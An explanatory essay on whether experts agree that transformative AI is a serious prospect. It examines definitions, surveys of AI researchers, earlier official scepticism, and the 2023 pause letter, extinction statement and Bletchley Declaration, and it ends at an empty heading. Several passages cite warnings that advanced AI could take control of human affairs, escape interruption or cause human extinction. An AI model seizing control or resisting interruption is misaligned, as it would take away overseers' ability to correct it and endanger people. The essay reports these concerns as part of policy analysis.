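# Is there a consensus that transformative AI is a serious prospect, and what would it imply for regulation?

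## What the claim says and what would count as a consensus

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Researchers have discussed machines of roughly human ability since Alan Turing's work in 1950, but for most of the time since, officials and many researchers treated the idea as remote. In 2023 governments, AI companies and prominent scientists began to say in public that AI would be very consequential, and people now often speak of a consensus. Lawmakers who hear that "the experts agree" still have to find out which experts agree and what they agree on.

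### The words

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave transformative AI its original definition: AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" those two revolutions. Since that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed version, which any one of three developments would satisfy:

- AI systems become able to do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
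- AI systems become able to do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, for about what human workers cost.
- A technology that is itself AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of the transition.

Transformative AI need not resemble a human mind. A system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments might speed up research enough to count, even if it were useless at most jobs. Karnofsky meant his term to be looser than three others then in use.

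The most demanding of those is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. Karnofsky used Wikipedia's, a machine that could do any intellectual task a human being can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, requires only that a system do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a survey of a standing panel, defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks,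 at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could easily meet the RAND review's definition but fall well short of the survey's.

The largest surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents that HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and asked them to consider feasibility, not adoption. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom used the same name for a less demanding standard, a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used the "every task" wording for one sample. For the other, it used "human-level machine intelligence", which has the same initials but means machines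 that collectively outperform the median paid worker on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Specialists confuse these definitions too. At one point, Sarma and colleagues attribute the "most human professions" wording to the survey by Grace and colleagues, which asked about every task.

Small changes in a question's wording can shift the answers by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, though one would expect similar dates. The researchers say they do not know why. The occupation question came after questions about truck drivers and surgeons, and thinking through particular jobs may have shifted people's expectations. Some respondents may also have pictured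 firms actually automating the jobs, although they were told not to.

The word "transformative" is ambiguous, which matters more for policy because politicians and consultants use it too. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four definitions of transformative AI and thought all of them somewhat ambiguous. Their own proposal starts from practically irreversible change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources. They then separate levels by how broad and how extreme the change is. AI is "narrowly transformative" if it irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. It is "transformative" if it changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. It is "radically transformative" if it shifts the measures of human progress, and only this level matches the agricultural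 and industrial revolutions.

On that scale, Karnofsky's transformative AI is the radical kind, while "transformative" alone means something much smaller. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Karnofsky wrote, later published a note explaining that it meant something much larger than what people usually mean by transformative technology or a "4th industrial revolution". *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) instead set the threshold at AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype*, written for European policymakers, chose "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". So a minister and a laboratory researcher who both call AI transformative may agree on little, because one may be thinking of a change like electrification and the other of a change like the industrial revolution.

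The confusion also makes people seem to disagree when they may not. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. Computer scientists mostly forecast when the capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast when the effects will appear. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right. Sarma and colleagues also note that participants in wargames held in 2024 recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. But definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, since people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still come to very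 different conclusions about timing and risk.

### Five claims that travel together

Someone who says that experts take transformative AI seriously may have any of these in mind:

1. AI of this kind is possible.
2. It may arrive within a period that policy can plan for, say ten or twenty years.
3. Its effects would be very large.
4. Some of those effects would be catastrophic.
5. Governments need new rules for it now.

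A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the next. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, whom Karnofsky quotes, once compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars, a problem perhaps hundreds or thousands of years off. His comparison implies that such AI is possible but that no one can usefully plan for it. Sarma and colleagues describe "economic skeptics", who may well expect AGI soon but think the economy will take decades to change, because factories, regulators and organisations adjust slowly.

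People who expect AI to have large effects may also expect those effects to be good. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad. Nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A headline could accurately describe this last group as optimistic about AI or as believing it could cause a catastrophe.

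Catastrophe does not depend on AGI either. Sarma and colleagues point out that systems well short of general intelligence might do serious damage in cybersecurity or biology, so someone can reject the grander forecasts and still worry. Definitions of "catastrophe" also differ. A 2026 study by two groups at MIT, described in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, counted as catastrophic more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The questions in the surveys of AI researchers are about human extinction or something comparably severe and permanent, which is far worse than a $100 billion loss.

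The claim about regulation differs somewhat from the others because it is partly about values. Two people who accept the same forecast may still weigh security against innovation differently.

### Three things people call a consensus

"Consensus" sometimes means that many people report similar beliefs when asked separately. Only a survey or something like it can establish that, and people's impressions of how much they agree with each other are unreliable. Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. Of these, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot", although the forecasts varied widely.

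Sometimes "consensus" means that many people signed the same text. The best-known example is a one-sentence statement from 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It includes no probability, date or proposed measure, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both honestly sign it. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) features five prominent people who share the warning but, in its words, "do not agree on the odds". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, says a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade is a not unreasonable estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, declines to give a percentage and argues that superhuman AI built with present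 methods would kill everyone. A signature is therefore only weak evidence of how strongly a person believes a statement, though it is good evidence that they will endorse it alongside others.

A government's official position is weak evidence of what people believe. A ministry can adopt a position that most of its staff privately doubt, and the next government can drop it. But unlike a survey, an official position gives officials a basis for spending money and drafting laws.

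### Whose agreement

The people who can best judge whether a machine can do something are not always good at judging when it will, or what would follow. Researchers who publish machine-learning papers are the easiest group to sample, and Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them, found through six leading publication venues, but caution that these are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Sampling from publications also probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues the survey used, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the survey's latest round.

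Employees of AI laboratories see the newest systems first. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%. Palisade Research, the non-profit behind the series, admits that the sample is not representative, because it approached people through its own contacts and safety teams are overrepresented. Employees also have an interest in how the public sees their employer, and one of the twelve, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious for that reason.

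Forecasters with good records on short-run questions, sometimes called superforecasters, are good at putting numbers on uncertainty, but their success over months may not carry over to unprecedented events decades away. Economists know more about how quickly firms and labour markets change. Governance specialists study institutions and law. The MIT study's panel of 272 included governance specialists alongside AI researchers, technologists and policy advisers.

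The mix of respondents can decide a survey's result. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that only 29 of the 170 respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey were leading AI experts by citation count. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and attendees presumably find the idea more plausible than most of their colleagues do.

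"Policymaker" is almost as loose. For the United States, Sarma and colleagues use it to mean the executive branch agencies, Congress and the national security community. It seems useful to distinguish people who can vote on a bill, sign an order or issue a rule from those who advise them. The MIT panel counted policy advisers among its experts, so the same adviser could be counted as evidence both that experts are worried and that policymakers are.

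### What makes a prospect serious

A serious prospect is an event probable enough to plan for. Calling an event a serious prospect is a much weaker claim than forecasting that it will happen. In a 2016 essay, for example, Karnofsky said that high-certainty forecasts were impossible. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, but was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would find a chance of at least 1%. These estimates were enough for him to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority.

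How probable an event must be to justify preparing for it depends on the stakes. Suppose that preparing costs $1 billion and would avert a tenth of a $1 trillion loss, saving $100 billion if the event occurs. On average, the preparation pays for itself once the probability passes 1%. If it would avert only a hundredth of the loss, the break-even point rises to 10%. Defence planners take a roughly similar approach. Sarma and colleagues observe that they prepare for contingencies without waiting for agreement on the odds. IDM reports that many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", which would normally trigger mandatory mitigation.

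News reports tend to give the year by which experts see a 50% chance. Even if that year sounds reassuringly distant, the chance within the next decade can be substantial. If someone thinks the chance is the same every year and the cumulative chance reaches 50% after thirty years, their chance for the first ten years is 1 − 0.5^(10/30), or about 21%. Actual forecasts follow a similar pattern. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, on the demanding definition above, and a 25% chance by 2039. Both figures assume that AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2039 is roughly 20%, though medians of separate answers do not strictly multiply. The forecast by Grace and colleagues gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

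A combined figure like that last one averages many individual curves, so it can hide how much people disagree. For example, two panels of a hundred people might each be asked for the probability of a catastrophe. In the first, everybody answers 18%. In the second, fifty people answer 1% and fifty answer 35%. The mean is 18% in both, though only the first panel agrees on the odds and nobody in the second believes that figure. The usual median is also 18% in both, because in the second panel it falls halfway between the two middle answers, 1% and 35%. Adding one more person who answers 1% would drop that panel's median to 1%.

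The better test is how widely the answers are spread and what share of people give a probability high enough to call for planning. If that threshold is 10%, everyone on the first panel sees a serious prospect, as does half of the second. If it is 1%, all two hundred people do, so even the divided panel agrees that the prospect is serious enough to plan for.

Real survey answers are less clear-cut than those of either panel. In the December 2024 round of the survey series run by the research group AI Impacts, researchers gave a mean probability of 18.3% and a median of 10% to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Portfolio reports that when the survey team pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. If a probability of at least 10% counts as a serious prospect, the researchers who replied are almost evenly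 divided over whether a catastrophe on that scale is one.

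## Why officials and many researchers dismissed the idea before 2023

In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy for the US president, reported a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". The council agreed.

People dismissed the idea for different reasons. Some thought that digital computers could not think, and some that the field kept promising more than it delivered. Others accepted that thinking machines might come but thought they were too far off to plan for, or complained that talk of them distracted from harm that computers were already doing. These opinions supported different policies, and new evidence can weaken one opinion without weakening another.

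### Computers cannot do it

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case that AI researchers were attempting something impossible. RAND hired him to evaluate its AI research, led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus concluded that the programs solved specific problems but did nothing to explain intelligence itself.

Dreyfus (1965) argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that early successes had misled researchers into thinking that hard problems were just bigger versions of easy ones. He described three human abilities that he thought digital programs lacked. A chess player is dimly aware of the whole board and notices a promising area without checking every move, which Dreyfus called fringe consciousness. Someone solving a problem can tell essential features from accidental ones. A listener can follow an ambiguous sentence without first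 making every word precise. Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four types and thought programmers could handle only the two that do not need these abilities. The other two would need computers "of an entirely different sort", whose only prototype was the human brain.

This claim is narrower than "no machine will ever think". It implied that a funder such as RAND had reason to buy useful programs for limited tasks, but that paying for more of them would not lead to general intelligence.

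Newell and Simon criticised the paper vigorously. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert of MIT accused Dreyfus of treating his own failure to imagine an algorithm as proof that none could exist, and mocked his explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess. Both sides turned out to be wrong about chess. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at it within ten years, but it took forty, until IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), critics then dismissed Deep Blue's method as brute force and not real intelligence. Success at a task can hardly refute the claim that machines don't think, since anyone can decide afterwards that the task never required thinking. For most policy questions, though, what a machine can do matters more than whether it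 thinks.

### The field does not deliver

Disappointing results hurt funding more than philosophical arguments did. In April 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), at the request of the director of the National Science Foundation, to examine the government's investment in machine translation. The committee reported in *Language and Machines* (1966) that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". Its standard was strict and excluded any output that a human had to edit. The committee preferred to fund the scientific study of language by computer and practical help for human translators, such as better reference works and faster production.

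The report was only 34 pages long, and Hutchins (1996) observes that it remained famous after people had forgotten what was in it. According to a notice in a computing journal, *The Nebulous future of machine translation*, the report had "disturbed a good many research administrators" and left the future of a twelve-year-old technology uncertain. Writing in *Science*, Nelson (1967) found only a few American institutions with translation projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA.

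Britain had a similar experience with AI as a whole. The Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to survey the field, and published his report in 1973. Lighthill saw value in automation for practical jobs and in computer models of the brain. He criticized the work meant to connect the two, mainly robots and general problem-solving programs, which he thought had fallen far short of what researchers had promised. One reason was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows so fast that a method that works on a toy problem becomes hopeless on a real one. Leading AI researchers argued against him in a televised debate, but government funding shrank and serious AI research continued at only a few British universities. The US Defense Department's research agency also cut back its AI funding in the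 mid-1970s.

These reports were fairly accurate about the next few years. The National Science and Technology Council remarked in 2016 that machine translation had become usable only "in the last several years", about half a century after ALPAC. But neither ALPAC nor Lighthill had evidence about what computers would do in fifty years, and disappointing results from one decade of research are weak evidence about that. The reports had a lasting influence mainly because they gave later officials a reason to discount whatever AI researchers promised.

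### Too distant to plan for

By 2015 AI was clearly producing results, and the usual argument became that it was too early to work on the problem. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most quoted version in an interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said of overpopulation on Mars that it was "just not productive to work on that right now", and that he felt the same about AI turning evil.

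Ng based his view that human-level AI was remote on the performance of translation systems. By then, they had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that people learn by a very different algorithm and that researchers would need significantly new ideas to match them. Unlike Dreyfus, he did not claim that the limit was permanent. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that Ng repeated the Mars comparison the next year but admitted that robots might be intelligent some day.

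Even if human-level AI is far away, people might still be able to prepare for it usefully now. Preparation might also take decades, or depend on research that people could begin immediately.

Two reports in the autumn of 2016 based advice to governments on the argument that transformative AI was far off. The first came from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford University. Its panel of seventeen, drawn from AI research, industry and the social sciences, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It considered machines with their own long-term goals unlikely in the near future, and wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". The panel's assignment was AI in a typical North American city up to 2030, excluding military uses, so its conclusion about the threat applied only to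 the near term. It had not studied the longer run, so "probably even possible" looks more like an aside than a finding.

The panel was firmer about regulation, agreeing in the chapter *Policy and Legal Considerations* that "attempts to regulate 'AI' in general would be misguided", because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ so much between fields. It wanted separate rules for separate industries. In *AI Policy, Now and in the Future*, the panel also expected AI techniques to advance gradually, which would give society time to adapt. It asked for more technical expertise in government, fewer legal obstacles to outside research on AI systems, and more money for studying their social effects.

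The panel's chapter *Guidelines for the Future* warns that scare-mongering could turn people against useful technology, but it also praises regulation that sets broad legal duties and backs them with "tough transparency requirements and meaningful enforcement". Its evidence was a study of privacy law, which found that detailed rules in Spain and France had led companies to concentrate on avoiding fines, while vaguer goals with strong transparency in Germany and the United States had led them to hire privacy professionals and take privacy seriously. Deirdre Mulligan, who co-wrote the study, sat on the committee that oversaw AI100.

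The White House published its own report in October. In it, the National Science and Technology Council said it was "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence within twenty years, and advised that "long-term concerns about super-intelligent General AI should have little impact on current ...". Whatever the timeline, it argued, the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research on longer-term capabilities.

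If that is true, officials never have to decide whose forecast is right. But this works only if every useful preparation is also worth making for other reasons. The council itself proposed some that make most sense if general AI may be coming. It wanted a committee to watch for milestones and report to senior officials, and it asked companies to tell the government when a milestone looked close. It also foresaw that monitoring would become harder if competition made the laboratories secretive. Researchers had mentioned transfer learning as one challenge, in which a model trained to translate English into Spanish could use that training to learn Chinese-to-French translation, or Russian poetry, much faster. By early 2023, publicly available chatbots were doing all of these tasks.

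The council relied on public comments for its view on regulation. It received 161 responses to its request, and the commenters generally thought that "broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at this time". They preferred to adapt existing law, for instance by updating vehicle safety rules for self-driving cars. The commenters were self-selected, so their responses show what interested parties wanted in 2016, not what experts in general believed. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, said his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough" of it.

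### A distraction from present harms

Other critics did not object to regulation. In a June 2016 *New York Times* essay, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, the researcher Kate Crawford argued that worrying about superintelligence distracted from discrimination by systems already in use. One of her examples was software that courts used to predict reoffending. Reporters had found that it wrongly labeled black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. AI100's panel cited her essay.

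Her argument supports rules on bias and more scrutiny of the companies that sell such systems. Several people who wrote to the White House asked for such measures, including ethics bodies to oversee algorithms and government remedies for people harmed by biased systems. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, analysed the comments and found that discrimination and social inequality prompted the most restrictive proposals.

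Jobs were the other present concern. InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015) reports that Ng, speaking at a conference in January 2015, named mass unemployment as the worst case for AI, ahead of killer robots. In December 2016, the White House followed its October report with one on automation and the economy, which called for "aggressive policy action" to help workers who lost out. The administration was therefore willing to recommend intervention where it thought the harm was near, even though it saw little reason to act on general AI.

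The White House's 2016 consultation gives little sign that long-term worries about AI crowded out short-term ones. It included one workshop on AI safety and control and three on other subjects, and the final report discussed fairness at length but gave superintelligence only about a page. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the groups most worried about superintelligence, still called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), because the council had acknowledged the risk and recommended research on it.

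### People who took it seriously anyway

Warnings about advanced AI are as old as the field. Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human abilities, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in *Science* that if people build a machine they cannot interrupt in time, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they want. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, argued in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The extinction warning is about thirty years older than the 1983 Vernor Vinge essay to which Klainerman (2026) traces it in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

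Some lesser-known researchers shared the worry. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie took of 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, around the time of Lighthill's survey. Almost none expected adult human-level machine intelligence within ten years. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk "negligible", but most of the others called it "substantial" and a few "overwhelming". Expectations of rapid progress were still low decades later. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of the 123 people who voted thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

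Müller and Bostrom's own survey, from 2012–13, found much shorter timelines, partly no doubt because its standard, competence at most human professions, was less demanding. They approached four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited living AI researchers they could find.

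| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Mean chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 35% |
| Artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 19% |
| Most-cited researchers | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 31% |

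The years are medians and exclude people who answered "never". The last column is the sum of two answers about the long-run effect on humanity, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", on the assumption that such machines will exist.

The most quoted result is the overall one, about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. The two conference groups, whose members gave two-thirds of the replies and knew the survey's organisers, raised that figure considerably. The Greek association and the most-cited researchers, who mostly do technical work, put the chance nearer one in five. Fewer than a third of the most-cited researchers replied, and those who did may have been the ones who found the question interesting. Still, these 29 senior researchers gave an average of 8% to existential catastrophe alone, a decade before most politicians had heard of the idea.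 The much larger AI Impacts survey of 2016 found a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes.

The White House cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, but the survey's figures are hard to square with "very unlikely" in twenty years. A straight line from a 10% chance in 2022 to 50% in 2040 gives about 41% by 2036, when the twenty years would end, and the same method gives about 28% for the most-cited researchers. The council's definition of general AI was more demanding, covering the full range of cognitive tasks. It also had a fair reason to distrust forecasts, because one review of 95 predictions made since 1950 had found that most put general AI about twenty years ahead, whenever they were made. But that record is a reason to doubt any confident forecast, including one that general AI would not arrive within twenty years. The council reported the survey's dates but left out its estimates of harm.

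Some people did speak publicly. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter on research priorities for making AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. The letter asked for research on topics from employment to the control of very capable systems, but it did not mention extinction or call for regulation. A month later Sam Altman, who then ran a start-up investment firm and would co-found OpenAI that December, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

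Governments were slower to act. In 2021 the second AI100 panel found "few easy answers" about what policies to enact and who should regulate, a much less confident position than the first panel's view that regulating AI in general would be "misguided". In September of that year, the British government stated in its National AI Strategy that it took seriously the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence whose goals do not match human ones. But this was a short passage in a ten-year plan that was mostly about investment, skills and innovation, and it imposed no legal duty on developers.

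### What was new in 2023

By 2023, the idea that machines might surpass and endanger people was more than seventy years old, and researchers had been giving it sizeable probabilities in surveys for at least a decade. Their estimates shifted again as the new chatbots appeared, but what powerful people would say in public changed more. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI while their companies were building such systems. The 2016 advice was that these concerns should have little impact on current policy, but ministers began to address them in summits and declarations.

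## What was agreed in 2023, and what the signed texts left out

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and within two months it had 100 million users. The company released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Scientists, companies and governments then took public positions in quick succession:

- Late March: the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
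- 1 May: Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.
- 16 May: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models.
- 30 May: Altman, Hinton and several hundred others signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.
- 21 July: seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
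- 30 October: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- 1 November: 28 countries and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration.

People who say a consensus formed in 2023 usually mean the letter, the sentence or the declaration. The three texts differ greatly in what a signatory had to believe and in what anyone had to do afterwards.

### The pause letter

The open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), contains the most demanding proposals. Its signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared protocols to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. The letter's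 footnote cites a much weaker precedent, a principle of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk".

The signatories also wanted lasting measures, including new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

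The letter's signatories committed to less about the future. They asserted that AI with human-competitive intelligence could pose profound risks, that current systems were starting to compete with people at general tasks, and that not even the developers could reliably control them. The most alarming ideas, such as nonhuman minds that might replace us, appear as questions, so signatories did not have to predict that they would happen. The letter gives no probability of disaster and no date for AGI. Its first footnote cites both Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence and a well-known paper on the present harms of language models, and someone worried about either could sign.

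Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories when the open letter was launched, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later reached 31,810. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Everyone else saw it only when asked to sign. The institute told readers who still thought AGI was hype "That's OK". It also admitted that some people had maliciously added false names, and that not all the real signatories agreed with every point.

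No leading laboratory announced a pause. Musk unveiled his own AI company, xAI, in July, before the six months would have ended.

### The sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, took the opposite approach and asked people to sign a single 22-word sentence. The sentence gives no probability, date or proposed measure. Putting extinction from AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war could mean that it is equally important or only that it belongs on the same list. Calling it a "global priority" also leaves open who should do what. But signatories did have to accept that the risk of extinction is real enough to deserve serious effort, which signing the pause letter did not require.

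According to the Center for AI Safety, its *Statement on AI Risk* was short because experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The sentence was meant to create "common knowledge" of that concern, so that each expert would know that the others shared it, and know that they all knew. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said at an event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that many academics were worried but "somewhat afraid to speak up". Hinton, similarly, did not sign the pause letter in March, and later said that he had not wanted to criticise Google while he worked there.

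The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the people who wrote the standard textbook on AI. Professors at Chinese universities and executives of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. Meta's leaders did not sign, and CIO Dive, a trade publication, found no signatories from Amazon or from Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models.

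The four signatories at the Brookings event in September 2023 had different ideas about what should follow. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a computer science degree, thought regulators would handle AI better than Congress could by passing a separate law for each use. But he was "agnostic" about whether to create one AI agency or give more power to existing ones, and wanted a commission of experts to advise first. The economist Anton Korinek had spent more than two years arguing for a dedicated agency.

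Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, wanted registration of the largest models first and licensing later. Under her plan nobody could sell or use an unregistered model, and developers would have to tell the regulator each model's size, training data, capabilities and test results. When Korinek asked about registration, Lieu doubted it would tell the government much, because so few companies could train such models and everyone knew who they were. Hadfield replied that outsiders knew far less about the newest models than they had about GPT-3. Hendrycks spoke more generally of shared standards. They could all sign without giving up their positions.

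### The Bletchley Declaration

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England agreed on a longer and more cautious text. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), they acknowledged a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and recognised that developers might have trouble keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration.

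A government could sign the declaration without expecting transformative AI. The text does not mention extinction, AGI or superintelligence, gives no probabilities, and uses the word "transformative" only in praise of AI's benefits. The governments called it especially urgent to understand the risks and the possible responses.

The governments also did not bind themselves to any rule. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding and to develop "respective risk-based policies", while recognising that their approaches might differ. They encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. They qualified their plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. They also agreed to consider the importance of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, a phrase that a government wanting few rules could cite.

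A smaller group went further the next day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and the main Western AI companies backed testing new models, before and after release, for capabilities that could threaten security or public safety. Even these governments planned to invest in testing only "depending on their circumstances". China, India and Brazil had joined the declaration but were not in this group. Their absence does not prove they refused, since the plan was for governments "with aligned interests" and Britain had kept some sessions for like-minded countries.

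Summit participants did not agree on the boldest proposals and left them to later summits in South Korea and France. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that several participants wanted to put voluntary commitments on a legal footing. One suggestion was to presume that a model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe. Another was for governments to test models early in training, when a developer could still change course easily.

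At Bletchley, support shrank as the proposals became more specific. Twenty-eight countries accepted that catastrophe was possible, ten backed a testing plan, and an unspecified number wanted legal duties.

This pattern holds among people with the power to act, but not in the total number of signatures. The pause letter collected about a hundred times as many names as the extinction statement had on its first day, but anyone could sign the letter online. The people who would have had to comply with it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, did not sign, although all three later signed the extinction statement.

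A company may find it easier to promise a safety test than to endorse a forecast. Meta and Amazon did not sign the extinction statement, which would have required no action from them in practice, but both joined the White House commitments and the Bletchley testing plan. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, publicly rejected the idea that AI threatened humanity's existence.

The lack of rules in the most widely signed texts does not show that signatories opposed rules, because anyone who wants many signatures will leave out whatever would lose some of them. Hadfield, for example, signed the 22-word statement and wanted licensing. A lawmaker cannot learn from the texts how many other signatories also wanted it.

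### Why opinion moved

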